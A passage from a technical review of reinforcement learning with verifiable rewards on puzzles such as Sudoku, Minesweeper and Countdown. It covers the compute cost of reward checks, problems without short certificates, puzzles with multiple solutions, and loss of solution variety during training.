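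Both amounts are small. A program that reads 100 million cells per second would finish the 194 million in two seconds. The *AdaC-GRPO* generator, including its solver, processes 3,000 puzzles a minute, so 10,000 would take between three and four minutes. Checking against the rules may not even take less computation than solving in advance. Over the 80 answers to one puzzle, matching at most 81 cells per answer to a known solution, instead of reading 243, saves about 13,000 operations. A solver that finishes an easy puzzle in fewer operations than that would reduce the total.

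Generating the answers takes far more computation. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it generates. If the model has 7 billion parameters and each answer is 1,000 tokens long, the 800,000 answers take about 10^19 operations, not counting updates to the network.

Measurements from real training runs agree that generation usually dominates. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, timed the training of 14-billion-parameter models with three kinds of reward:

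| Task and reward | Generating answers | Computing rewards | Updating the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, rule-based check | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Code, running the program | 66% | 13% | 21% |
| Open-ended tasks, judged by a 7-billion-parameter model | 71% | 7% | 22% |

Generation takes a similar or larger share of the time in other systems. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65% to 72%. In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 84% of the time for a code model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more.

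Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, timed a program that scores every move a language model makes while filling a Sudoku grid. The program goes beyond a rule check by using the unique solution and the current constraints to identify the moves a careful solver would make next. Scoring took 0.065 milliseconds per move and 2.4 milliseconds per update of the network.

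A learned reward model takes more time than a rule-based reward, but still not much. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) compares several rewards with a random one, which takes almost no time to compute. A training step took 122 seconds with the random reward, 0.7% longer with a rule-based reward, and 8.3% longer with the learned reward model. *Dockerless* (2026) tests a more elaborate verifier for programming tasks, a model that explores the code in several steps before giving a verdict. Generating an attempt took 2,308 seconds on average, and the verifier accounted for 7.2% of the total time per attempt.

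So speed is a weak reason for choosing a rule check over a learned reward model. In these examples, even a check that took no time would have cut training time by less than a tenth. The figures don't include the work of collecting judgments and training the reward model, which can be considerable.

### Questions without a short certificate

A solution is easy to check because it contains all the information the checking program needs. Some puzzles instead require an answer such as "impossible" or "there are 12 solutions", which may contain almost none of the information needed to check it.

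The relevant class is often coNP, the counterpart of NP. It contains the yes-or-no problems in which every *no* has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. "Is this puzzle unsolvable?" is one of them, because a single solution proves that the answer is no. A yes means that every possible attempt fails, and nobody knows how to prove this briefly in all cases. The hardest problems in coNP are called coNP-complete. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting how many certificates an instance of an NP problem has.

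| What the checker must establish | Puzzle example | Complexity of the general problem |
|---|---|---|
| No solution exists | A Sudoku whose clues turn out to be incompatible | coNP-complete |
| A given solution is the only one | A newly made Sudoku | coNP-complete |
| A given solution is the best | The shortest round trip through a set of towns | coNP-complete |
| The number of solutions is correct | A Sudoku with too few clues | #P-complete |
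| Two formulas are equivalent | Two translations of a knights-and-knaves puzzle | coNP-complete |

A puzzle in which a single islander says "I am a knave" has no solution. A knight could not say it because it would be false, and a knave could not say it because it would be true. This puzzle has only two cases to check, but each additional islander doubles the number of cases, so 30 islanders give about a billion. A symbolic solver can usually rule out many cases at once, though no known method does so quickly for every puzzle.

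Trainers therefore tend to compute the answer in advance and store it. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) train language models to use symbolic solvers on puzzles where the task is to decide whether a set of constraints can be satisfied. The reward compares the model's yes or no with the known answer, so a blind guess is right half the time if the two answers are equally common. To discourage guessing, Sun and Meel give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer scores −1 − ε, a blind guess scores −ε/2 on average, which is less than the 0 for "I don't know".

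Yato and Seta studied uniqueness through the Another Solution Problem, which is to find a different solution to a puzzle when one is already known. Knowing one solution sometimes makes it easy to find another. For example, colouring a map with three colours so that neighbours differ is NP-complete in general, but anyone who has one colouring can get another by swapping two of the colours. Knowing a Sudoku solution does not help in this way. *When Natural Variables Are Not Enough* describes the proof as a solution-preserving translation into Sudoku of another NP-complete problem, completing a partly filled Latin square (a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column, without Sudoku's boxes). Because the solutions correspond, finding a second Sudoku grid is as hard as finding a second Latin square.

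Deciding whether another solution exists is thus NP-complete, and certifying that none exists is coNP-complete. Williams did the latter by giving a solver the puzzle, its known solution, and one extra constraint:

$$\text{number of cells that agree with the known solution}\;\le\;80.$$

This excludes the known grid and no other. If the solver proves that the constraints are now impossible to satisfy, the solution is unique.

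All 32,000 proofs succeeded, so the computation they require is no obstacle for ordinary Sudoku. However, certifying a solution often takes more computation than finding it. With the less efficient encoding, 1,928 puzzles required measurable search for both tasks, and the proof took a median of 1.64 times as many steps as finding the solution. For some puzzles, the proof took fewer steps.

Many puzzles have a short proof that their solution is unique. If the two elementary rules fill the entire grid, every digit was forced, so no other solution can exist. This covers the 29,658 puzzles mentioned above, or 93% of the collection. The list of forced moves is the proof, and a program can check it in time polynomial in the grid size. The coNP result concerns puzzles for which such a list may not exist.

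It is easy to check that a proposed round trip visits every town in a set and to measure its length. Confirming that it is the shortest is harder because that means ruling out every shorter trip, although finding one shorter trip is enough to disprove it. A trainer can avoid this difficulty by asking for a trip no longer than some target, since any trip that meets the target is a certificate that is easy to check. The policy then gets no extra reward for beating the target.

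Sudoku also has optimization problems of this kind. Williams asked for the fewest clues one can delete to give a puzzle a second solution. A list of clues to delete and the second solution prove that this many deletions are enough. Proving that fewer are not enough requires a search over all competing grids. The solver found the exact minimum for all 320 puzzles in the test.

Sun and Meel give the example of counting the ways a factory can pack exactly 50 widgets in boxes of 4 and boxes of 6. There are four: 2 boxes of 4 with 7 boxes of 6, then 5 with 5, 8 with 3, and 11 with 1. If a model answers only "four", the checker has nothing to substitute into the rules. Even if the model lists all four ways, the checker can confirm only that there are at least four, and must do its own work to exclude a fifth. Counting is at least as hard as solving, because a count above zero means a solution exists.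 It can be much harder, since the number of solutions may grow exponentially and a program that lists them one by one would take correspondingly long.

Counting is useful for training a solver to play Minesweeper, in which the player must avoid hidden mines. When no move is certain to be safe, the best guess is the cell least likely to hold a mine. If all layouts are equally likely, the probability that a cell holds a mine is the number of layouts that fit the visible numbers and have a mine in that cell, divided by the number of layouts that fit the visible numbers. Yuan and colleagues use this probability to reward moves. Their boards have 25 cells and five mines, so at most 53,130 layouts are possible, and the calculation takes about half a millisecond per move. On a large board, counting the layouts could become impractical.

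The formulas *A* ⇔ ¬*B* and (*A* ∨ *B*) ∧ (¬*A* ∨ ¬*B*) both mean that exactly one of the two islanders is a knight, but comparing them as text would produce a false negative. Checking equivalence by listing all cases works for two variables, but *n* variables give 2^*n* cases.

Sun and Meel need this test because they reward a model for translating a puzzle correctly into logic, as well as for the final answer. With *F* as the reference formula and *G* as the model's, they give the solver Z3 the combined formula

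$$(F\wedge\neg G)\;\vee\;(\neg F\wedge G).$$

An assignment makes this true exactly when it satisfies one formula but not the other. If Z3 proves that no such assignment exists, the translation is correct. A single counterexample shows that it is wrong.

Slow checks need a time limit, and the trainer must decide how to treat checks that exceed it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training in which a verification tool tries to prove that a program meets its specification. The limit is 30 seconds for one tool and 90 for another. Running out of time counts as failure, so a correct program whose proof takes too long becomes a false negative. When preparing examples for an earlier training stage, Sun and Meel instead discarded puzzles on which the solver ran out of time. This keeps doubtful labels out of the data but probably also removes some of the hardest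 puzzles.

Even proof checking doesn't have to slow training much. When a 35-billion-parameter model was trained with program proofs, updating the model took just over half of each hour-long step, and generating answers took about a third. The rest covered all reward computation, and much of the checking ran while the model was still generating other answers.

### Checkers that solve the puzzle

A checker can use as much computation as a solver, as long as it is practical to run. Many tasks are hard for a language model reasoning in words but easy for a short program, so the checker can solve them itself and compare answers. Zeng and colleagues list two advantages that a checker may have over the model. The first is that it can run programs, which the model is not allowed to do during the exercise. For example, their checker tests whether a model has sorted a list by sorting the list itself.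 The second is that checking can be easier than solving, the asymmetry associated with NP. They compare exercises like the sorting task to teaching a pupil to multiply by hand even though calculators exist.

He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, use a language model to write new training tasks together with their checkers. One task asks for the cheapest path from the top left to the bottom right of a grid of numbers, moving only right or down:

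| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

The model must give only the smallest total, so the checker cannot confirm the answer by adding up a path. It uses dynamic programming, a method that solves small parts of a problem and reuses the results. The smallest total for reaching any cell is the cell's own number plus the smaller of the totals for the cell above and the cell to the left. Working from the top left gives 24, for the path that goes straight down the first column and then along the bottom row. This grid has only 20 possible paths, but a 20×20 grid has about 35 billion, and dynamic programming still needs only one short calculation for each of the 400 cells. Finding the best answer is therefore not always hard, and this problem is in a much easier class than finding the shortest round trip.

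When filtering the generated tasks, He and colleagues keep only those where the checker can verify an answer without a reference solution, as with Sudoku, or where a program can efficiently solve a task that is hard to do by hand. The second condition allows tasks that are no easier to check than to solve.

Solving can also let a trainer reward individual moves. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A program can check a finished solution by replaying it, but this does not evaluate each move. Yuan and colleagues search outward from the current position for the shortest solution and reward every move that begins one. On their 7×7 boards with three boxes, the search takes 98 milliseconds per move, about 1,500 times as long as their Sudoku program, and adds roughly 1.1 seconds to each update. That is still practical, but the number of positions grows rapidly with board size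 and the number of boxes. On much larger boards, the search could become too slow to score each move, while replaying a finished solution would still take only one step per move.

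## When a puzzle has several valid solutions

When a puzzle has several solutions, a complete rule check rewards all of them, but answer matching rewards only the stored one.

### A 4×4 Sudoku with two solutions

In a 4×4 Sudoku, each row, column and 2×2 box must contain the digits 1 to 4. Take the finished grid with rows 1234, 3412, 2143 and 4321, and blank the first and third cells of the top two rows:

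| | Puzzle | First completion | Second completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | · 2 · 4 | 1 2 3 4 | 3 2 1 4 |
| Row 2 | · 4 · 2 | 3 4 1 2 | 1 4 3 2 |
| Row 3 | 2 1 4 3 | 2 1 4 3 | 2 1 4 3 |
| Row 4 | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 |

The top two rows and the first and third columns each lack a 1 and a 3. Putting 1 in the top left cell forces the other three blanks and gives the first completion, while putting 3 there gives the second. No other digit fits, so there are exactly two solutions. If the generator stored the first completion as the answer, answer matching rejects the second, which is a false negative.

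Now suppose a policy writes eight answers to this puzzle. Four are valid, but only one of them is the stored grid.

| Answer | Number in the group | Advantage under answer matching | Advantage under a rule check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First completion (stored) | 1 | +2.65 | +1 |
| Second completion | 3 | −0.38 | +1 |
| Grid that breaks a rule | 4 | −0.38 | −1 |

Answer matching penalizes the second valid completion exactly as much as a grid that breaks a rule. It also reinforces the stored grid as if it were a rare success, even though the policy solved the puzzle in half of its attempts.

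How much harm this does depends on how the generator chose the stored grid. Suppose it chose at random. If it had stored the second completion, three answers in this group would have counted as right, with an advantage of +1.29 each, and the other five would have got −0.77. Averaged over the two possible stored grids, the advantage is +0.94 for the first completion, +0.46 for the second and −0.58 for a grid that breaks a rule. The policy can therefore still learn the rules over many such puzzles, but from a noisier signal. Even a perfect solver would earn only half the available reward, or 1/*m* if every puzzle had *m* solutions.

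The stored grids may also follow a pattern. A backtracking solver that tries digits in increasing order would always first find the completion with 1 in the top left cell. A policy trained on its output could learn to put the smaller digit first, which is not a rule of Sudoku.

### Imitating one of many solutions

Solvers trained to imitate example solutions can also fail when a puzzle has several solutions. In *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces*, Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues (2020) tested a published Sudoku network that fills all the cells at once. It solved 96% of puzzles with one solution but less than 25% of puzzles with several. Its training set contained only puzzles with one solution, so conflicting labels cannot explain the drop.

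Adding puzzles with several solutions to the training set does not necessarily help. Nandwani and colleagues show why with an output of two bits, where 01 and 10 are both valid and the trainer adds up the losses for the two. Let *p* be the probability that the network gives to a 1 in the first position. One solution has a 0 there and the other a 1, so the loss for that bit is

$$-\log p-\log(1-p),$$

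which is smallest at *p* = 0.5. The second bit also settles at 0.5. Because the network chooses each bit independently, it now gives 00, 01, 10 and 11 a probability of 1/4 each, and half of its probability is on invalid answers. The 4×4 puzzle is worse. Its four blank cells would each have even odds of 1 and 3, and only 2 of the 16 combinations are valid.

The summed loss, which adds up the losses against each stored solution, is provably an inconsistent estimator of the true error, meaning that more data does not make it converge to the right value. For example, if the loss is 0 when the network's answer equals a stored solution and 1 when it differs, a network that correctly outputs one of two stored solutions still receives a loss of 1 from the other.

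The first remedy, MinLoss, computes the loss against each stored solution and trains only on the smallest. If the loss is 0/1 and every solution is stored, the average of these smallest losses equals the network's error rate on the training puzzles, so the estimator is consistent.

However, MinLoss chooses the target from the network's current output, so an unlucky start can lock in a bad choice. In the paper's example, a classifier must label ten points on a line with a single boundary. Five points at 1 and one point at −2 must get the label 1, while four points at −1 may get either label. The boundary starts at 0, and points to its left get the label 0. MinLoss therefore trains the classifier to label the points at −1 as 0, and the boundary settles at −0.55, which leaves the point at −2 mislabelled. If the target for the points at −1 had been 1, the classifier could have labelled all ten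 points correctly.

The main method, SelectR, trains a second network to choose among the stored solutions. This selector takes the solutions and a prediction from a recent copy of the solver, and gives each solution a probability. Its reward is the number of cells in which the chosen solution matches the solver's prediction, so it learns to favor targets that the solver can reach easily. Unlike MinLoss, it can keep some weight on other solutions, which lets the solver recover from a bad early choice. The selector learns by policy gradient, but the solver still learns by imitation. The method uses no rule check because, in this setting, the network must learn the rules from examples.

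The experiments covered three puzzles:

- N-Queens asks for queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The networks trained on 10×10 boards and took the test on 11×11 boards, with five queens already placed.
- Futoshiki is a number grid with no repeats in any row or column and with "greater than" signs between some cells. Training used 5×5 grids and testing 6×6.
- The Sudoku puzzles had 17 to 34 clues, and half had several solutions. The training set stored at most five solutions per puzzle.

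Any valid solution counted as correct in the test. The figures are percentages of puzzles solved, averaged over three runs:

| Test puzzles | Sum over stored solutions | One fixed solution | Only puzzles with one solution | MinLoss | SelectR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-Queens, one solution | 70.6 | 72.9 | 75.1 | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| N-Queens, several | 55.3 | 61.1 | 66.9 | 77.2 | 79.7 |
| Futoshiki, one solution | 65.6 | 65.5 | 67.6 | 76.8 | 78.0 |
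| Futoshiki, several | 15.0 | 14.2 | 19.1 | 70.4 | 71.6 |
| Sudoku, one solution | 87.9 | 87.5 | 89.2 | 88.3 | 88.7 |
| Sudoku, several | 9.1 | 13.7 | 66.4 | 76.9 | 81.7 |

The method in the second column is the closest to ordinary practice, in which a dataset holds one arbitrary solution per puzzle. On Sudokus with several solutions, it did almost as badly as summing the losses. Even a few ambiguous puzzles in the training data can lower accuracy. Only 7% of the N-Queens training boards had several solutions, yet removing them raised accuracy on boards with one solution from 70.6% to 75.1%. Most of the improvement on ambiguous puzzles came from MinLoss, and the selector added between 1 and 5 points. All the methods got worse as the number of solutions grew, whereas puzzles with many solutions are generally easier for symbolic solvers.

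These results concern networks that choose every cell independently. A language model writes one digit after another, so it can give 1 and 3 even odds in the first blank cell of the 4×4 puzzle and then fill the other three cells to match. Nandwani and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it.

Training with a rule check avoids the averaging problem even for a network that chooses cells independently. The average reward is then the total probability of all valid answers. In the two-bit example, with *p* and *q* as the probabilities of a 1 in the first and second positions, it equals

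$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q.$$

When *p* and *q* are both 0.5, the average reward is 0.5 and its slope is zero, but this point is unstable. If *p* falls slightly below 0.5 by chance, the reward increases with *q*, and once *q* rises above 0.5, the reward increases as *p* falls. The network therefore moves towards 01, where the average reward is 1.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits this account. They used 10,000 Sudokus with two or more solutions and held out a tenth for testing. Their diffusion model solved 96.3% of the test puzzles after imitation. Further training with the rule check raised this to 100%, while further imitation raised it only to 97.2%. But they did not try answer matching on these puzzles, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from accepting every solution. The model also had little room to improve after imitation. With 34 or 35 clues, each puzzle probably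 had few solutions, and a diffusion model can settle on one gradually as it removes the noise.

### Loss of variety under a rule check

A rule check gives every valid answer the same reward, so training on it doesn't encourage a solver to keep producing more than one. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every policy that produces only valid answers is optimal under such a reward. For the 4×4 puzzle, a solver gets an average reward of 1 whether it always writes the first completion, always writes the second, or alternates between them.

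In practice, training tends to favour whichever solution is already more common. In the group of eight above, every valid answer has an advantage of +1, but the second completion appears three times and the first only once, so the second gets three times the total push. For two valid answers *y*₁ and *y*₂, Lochab and colleagues derive the expected change in their log-ratio at each update:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right]=\eta\,A^{+}K\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big).$$

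Here η is the learning rate, *K* the group size and *A*⁺ the advantage of a valid answer. The more common answer increases its lead over the other, and does so faster as the gap widens. Once the rarer answer's probability is far below 1/*K*, most groups do not contain it, so it has little chance of recovering. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, GRPO converged on one even when all three started equally likely, and chance differences in the first samples determined which one.

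The same theory implies that the narrowing can stop early. When all the answers in a group are valid, their advantages are zero, so the proportions stop changing. A policy that quickly becomes reliable on a puzzle may therefore keep some variety in its answers.

In experiments, training substantially narrowed the range of solutions that language models produced. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of five tasks in which a program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. One task is to finish colouring a six-vertex graph with three colours so that connected vertices differ. These puzzles have between 4 and 12 solutions. The benchmark measures variety as the probability that two valid answers to the same problem are different solutions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, variety fell in 14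 of 15 comparisons, one for each combination of three training algorithms and five tasks.

They also tested seven released models, including GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. On the hardest graph puzzles in this test, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were valid, but eight attempts at a puzzle produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Even 512 attempts per puzzle missed many known solutions. This does not show that RLVR caused the narrowness, because the test did not include versions of these models from before that training.

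Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, followed the process during training. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A solver can list all the solutions, so they could measure coverage, the share of all valid solutions that appear in 320 attempts. They studied one model trained with PPO, an older policy-gradient algorithm, and another trained with GRPO:

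| Model and training step | Success in one attempt | Puzzles solved within 256 attempts | Coverage of valid solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

Some of the lost coverage comes from puzzles that the later model no longer solves at all. But coverage also fell, from 56.4% to 28.6%, on the 58 puzzles that the PPO model solved at both points.

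Training mostly changed which solutions the model began, and it could still carry out many of those it had stopped producing. Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their first number and operation, such as "4 ×". On its own, the later PPO model completed a solution from a chosen group in only 1.8% of attempts. When they supplied the opening, it did so in 21.2%, compared with 11.3% for the earlier model with the same kind of help.

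Producing the same valid Sudoku grid every time is harmless if the user needs only one. The drop in puzzles solved within 256 attempts is a more serious problem, because it limits how much repeated sampling can help. Variety also helps when an option becomes unavailable. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed an option, such as one of the colours, after the model had answered, models trained to keep several solutions were more likely to have a valid answer left.

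### Keeping more than one solution

Changing how reward is distributed within a group of answers can preserve variety. Lochab and colleagues shift some of the advantage from common valid answers to rare ones. On mathematics problems, this raised the share that a model solved within 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points, with negligible extra computation. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) also gives more credit to unusual correct strategies. In a comparison on 20 competition problems, its model covered more of the known human methods on 4 and the same number on the other 16. Such methods can reinforce a rare solution only when the policy produces it.

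d'Aliberti and colleagues instead store one example of each solution that the policy finds and keep training on all of them equally. On harder graph-colouring puzzles, a model with half a billion parameters solved 76.3% within eight attempts, compared with 20.2% without the stored examples. A variant that rehearsed solutions in proportion to how often the policy had found them was about as accurate across the five tasks. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to come mainly from rehearsing successes, while equal weighting adds variety. The method needs extra computation for up to 16 stored answers at each update, and it cannot preserve a solution that the policy never finds. With a larger model it made little difference on a meal-planning task that the model already did well.

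A penalty for drifting from the original model can also preserve variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes a form of penalty that continually reinforces what the model had already learned. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' experiments, a penalty strong enough to match the variety their own method produced reduced accuracy on average, although it did better on two tasks where the original model already produced many solutions.

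Another approach is to stop training on puzzles the policy can already solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that further updates on such problems teach the model little and make its answers less varied. Updating only on problems with no observed success let the trained model solve more difficult problems within 256 attempts than the original model. Zhang and colleagues also drop puzzles once their model has solved them, though their aim was to focus on difficult ones.

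Some variety can be recovered after training. Zhou and Li blended some layers of the late PPO model with those of an earlier version, which raised coverage from 11.1% to 15.2% without lowering accuracy. Taking half of the attempts from the earlier model raised coverage to 21.1%, but the single-attempt success rate fell from 27.8% to 16.1%. Asking the model for a different method had little effect.

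Imitation gave the highest coverage in the study. A language model trained on solutions listed by a solver reached 70.9% coverage, with a 33.3% success rate in one attempt. The late GRPO model succeeded more often, at 42.9%, but covered only 26.8%. Coverage rose from 47.1% with one stored solution per puzzle to 76.6% with eight. This suggests that a model that writes its answer in sequence can learn from several solutions without averaging them, whereas a network that fills all the cells at once may average them. However, a solver must find those solutions in advance.

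These methods, except for imitation and the adjustments made after training, depend on a reliable verifier. *MS-TTRL* (2026) makes this point about methods that favour rare answers. Under answer matching, such methods would make things worse, because they could only spread probability among answers the verifier accepts, and an answer-matching verifier accepts only one.

### Intended answers and false claims of uniqueness

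A rule check cannot identify which of several valid answers a puzzle's setter intended. This rarely matters for Sudoku, but it does for riddles and word puzzles. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) collects 23,777 puzzles from a website where the person who posts a puzzle can mark only one answer as accepted. One of its authors, who knows the site well, estimates that about 5% of the puzzles, or roughly 1,200, have more than one valid answer. Setters often confirm other valid answers in the comments, but the benchmark does not yet use those answers. Ambiguity is far more common when the task is to infer a rule from examples, because many rules usually fit.

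A rule check can also reward guessing when a deduction puzzle has more than one solution. Suppose islander A says "B is a knight" and B says "A is a knight". Both could be knights, or both could be knaves. A rule check accepts either assignment, although neither follows from the statements. The correct response is that the puzzle does not determine the answer, but a check that accepts only assignments would give this response 0. An assignment that satisfies the rules can be deduced from the statements only if it is the only solution.

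Puzzles that are supposed to have one solution sometimes have more. *SymStep* (2026) requires each of its logic puzzles to have exactly one, but an automated test found two puzzles with two solutions each. An undetected error of this kind would matter for the combined reward of Zhang and colleagues, which uses answer matching whenever a puzzle's solution is supposed to be unique. It would also matter for puzzles that ask only one question, such as who owns the fish, because the verifier usually compares the solver's answer with a single stored name. The error does no harm if both solutions name the same owner, but if they name different owners, the verifier rejects a defensible answer.

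### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to check that each puzzle has only one solution. *BeyondBench* (2025) uses a backtracking search that stops as soon as it finds a second solution. For the 4×4 puzzle, the search finds the completion with 1 in the top left cell, backs up, finds the one with 3 and stops. If there is no second solution, the search must rule out every alternative, which takes little computation for ordinary Sudoku but can take a lot for other puzzles.

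The trainer can discard puzzles that have several solutions. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) does this with programming problems that allow several correct outputs. How much this hurts performance depends on which puzzles the solver will face later. In the Sudoku experiment by Nandwani and colleagues, training only on puzzles with one solution gave the best result on such puzzles, 89.2%. On puzzles with several solutions, it gave 66.4%, compared with 81.7% for SelectR.

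A puzzle with several solutions can be kept by adding clues until only one solution remains. In the 4×4 example, revealing any one of the four blank cells is enough. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) generates logic puzzles by choosing a solution at random and adding true clues until no other solution fits. It then deletes every unnecessary clue, since extra clues may make the puzzle easier. Each change requires another uniqueness test. Clues that are not chosen to fit a common solution may leave the puzzle with none. *AutoLogi* (2025) guards against this by searching for a valid answer before accepting a generated puzzle, which also exposes faulty checking programs.

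If any valid solution will do, a puzzle doesn't need a unique solution as long as the reward checks the rules instead of matching a stored answer. Zeng and colleagues chose a rule check for their Sudoku task for this reason. However, somebody has to write the check correctly for each type of puzzle. Programming contests have long faced the same problem. *CodeContests+* (2025) uses a language model to read each problem and decide whether it allows several correct outputs. If it does, the model writes a special checking program, and otherwise it picks a ready-made one. These programs can also be wrong, and *CodeHacker* (2026) had to use improved versions for its tests because weak original checkers gave false verdicts.

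The trainer can also state in the instructions which solution is preferred, such as the grid that forms the smallest number when read row by row. The 4×4 puzzle then has one right answer, beginning 1234, and answer matching is fair again. But the task becomes harder, because the policy must also make sure that no smaller valid grid exists, and the generator must do the same before it stores the answer. For a puzzle with thousands of solutions, that can take much more work than finding one.

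## Training experiments with small networks built for puzzles

Most early research on small puzzle networks used no reward. From about 2018, researchers tried to write the rules into the network's loss or structure, or had the network learn them from solved examples. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested a 0/1 reward on Sudoku and several other tasks, and a few smaller experiments followed in 2026.

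### Constraint losses and solver layers, 2018 to 2025

A constraint loss penalises a network for giving probability to answers that break the rules. One well-known version, the semantic loss of 2018, is the negative logarithm of the total probability that the network gives to valid answers:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sum_{y\ \text{valid}}\pi(y\mid x).$$

The total probability of all valid answers is also the average reward under a rule check. Reward training has to estimate it from sampled answers, while the semantic loss computes it exactly. The gradient of the semantic loss is the reward gradient divided by the total probability, which keeps the signal strong even when valid answers are very unlikely. However, summing over all valid answers is a form of counting, which can take exponentially long. For a Sudoku with one solution, if the constraint includes the clues, the sum has a single term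 and the loss equals the usual imitation loss for that solution.

Many practical versions therefore use approximations. CTSketch, which *Casper* (2026) uses as a baseline, approximates the probability that the nine digits in a unit are all different and adds up these probabilities over the 27 units. It combines the sum with a reward that a program in the logic language Prolog computes for each board. A-NesI, another of the paper's baselines, trains a small network to predict whether pairs of cells satisfy the rules, then trains the solver on those predictions. The small network resembles a learned reward model, but it learns from the rules rather than from anyone's judgments.

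Constraint losses helped, but the networks still got most answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues collected results for networks that had to find the shortest path through a 4×4 grid with missing edges. A plain network produced a valid path in 7.0% of tests and the correct one in 5.6%. The semantic loss raised these figures to 69.9% and 28.5%. On Sudoku, a recurrent network trained with a later approximation of this loss solved 28.2% of the puzzles in one collection, compared with 24.0% for a transformer trained by plain imitation.

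SATNet, a 2019 network, contains a solver as one of its layers. The layer stores rules as logical clauses with adjustable weights and searches for true-or-false values that satisfy as many clauses as possible. This search gives no useful gradient, so SATNet replaces it with a continuous problem. Training can then pass the error on a solved grid back through the layer to adjust the rules. Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* that SATNet learned to solve easy Sudokus. But when the clues were pictures of digits, it failed unless the training data also labelled those digits.

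Other methods call a solver during training. The network predicts the constraints or costs of a problem, the solver finds the best answer, and the trainer uses that answer to correct the predictions. This can be slow, since the problems may be NP-hard and the solver has to run repeatedly as the predictions change.

Defresne and colleagues removed the solver from training. Their network learns a cost for each pair of values in two cells, such as a very high cost for two 7s in one row. The loss asks how well these costs predict each cell of a solved grid from all the others:

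$$-\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid \text{all other cells}).$$

Each term in the loss compares only the possible values of one cell, so no search is needed. Networks trained with the standard form of this loss have trouble learning constraints that become redundant once the other cells are known. In a finished Sudoku, the eight other digits in a row already determine the ninth, so a network that has learned the row rule gains little from learning the column and box rules. Defresne and colleagues fix this by hiding some of the other cells at random during training.

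After training, an exact solver fills in the grid using the constraints the network has learned. The method solved every puzzle in a hard Sudoku test. It also solved every puzzle in the multi-solution collection on which the best network of Nandwani and colleagues reached 81.7%, but this comparison is uneven because their network had to fill in the grid itself. The method needed a fraction of the data and training time of other hybrid methods.

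### Treating denoising as a sequence of decisions

Zhang and colleagues wanted a network that could solve puzzles without a solver at test time. Their diffusion model represents each Sudoku cell with nine numbers, one per digit. A cell given as a clue has a 1 for its digit and 0 for the other eight. After the model removes noise in 20 steps, each cell gets the digit with the largest number.

The first training stage is imitation. The trainer adds noise to the unknown cells of a solved grid, and the network learns to predict that noise. As in other imitation training, the loss is an average over the grid, so one wrong digit barely raises it.

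The second stage uses the 0/1 reward. Zhang and colleagues treat each denoising step as a decision, in which the state is the current noisy grid and the action is the slightly cleaner grid that follows. The network predicts the average of the next grid, and the sampler adds a known amount of random variation. This makes it possible to compute how probable each step was, which the policy gradient requires. Only the finished grid receives a reward, and its advantage *A* applies to all 20 steps:

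$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[A\sum_{t=1}^{20}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\Big].$$

Here *x*ₜ is the grid with *t* steps left. The update moves the network's prediction at each step towards the grid the sampler drew if the attempt succeeded, and away from it if the attempt failed.

In the first pass through the training set, the policy makes 64 attempts at each puzzle. Later passes drop the puzzles that it solved on every attempt and rank the rest by success rate. In each batch, the hardest eighth get 256 attempts, the next quarter get 128, and the others get 64. The extra attempts make it less likely that the policy fails every attempt at a hard puzzle. If it has a 1% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is 47% with 64 attempts and 92% with 256.

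Sampling is expensive, so the trainer uses each batch for several updates. After the first update, however, the attempts come from a slightly outdated policy. The trainer corrects for this with the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a step, and limits how much the ratio can count:

$$\min\big(I_tA,\ \operatorname{clip}(I_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),\qquad I_t=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}.$$

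With ε = 0.2, for example, a step from a successful attempt stops affecting the update once it has become 20% more probable, and a step from a failed attempt stops once it has become 20% less probable. Zhang and colleagues present clipping as protection against overfitting and reward hacking. Clipping limits the change from one batch, but the old policy is replaced regularly, so small changes can still add up to a large one.

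### Reward training against more imitation

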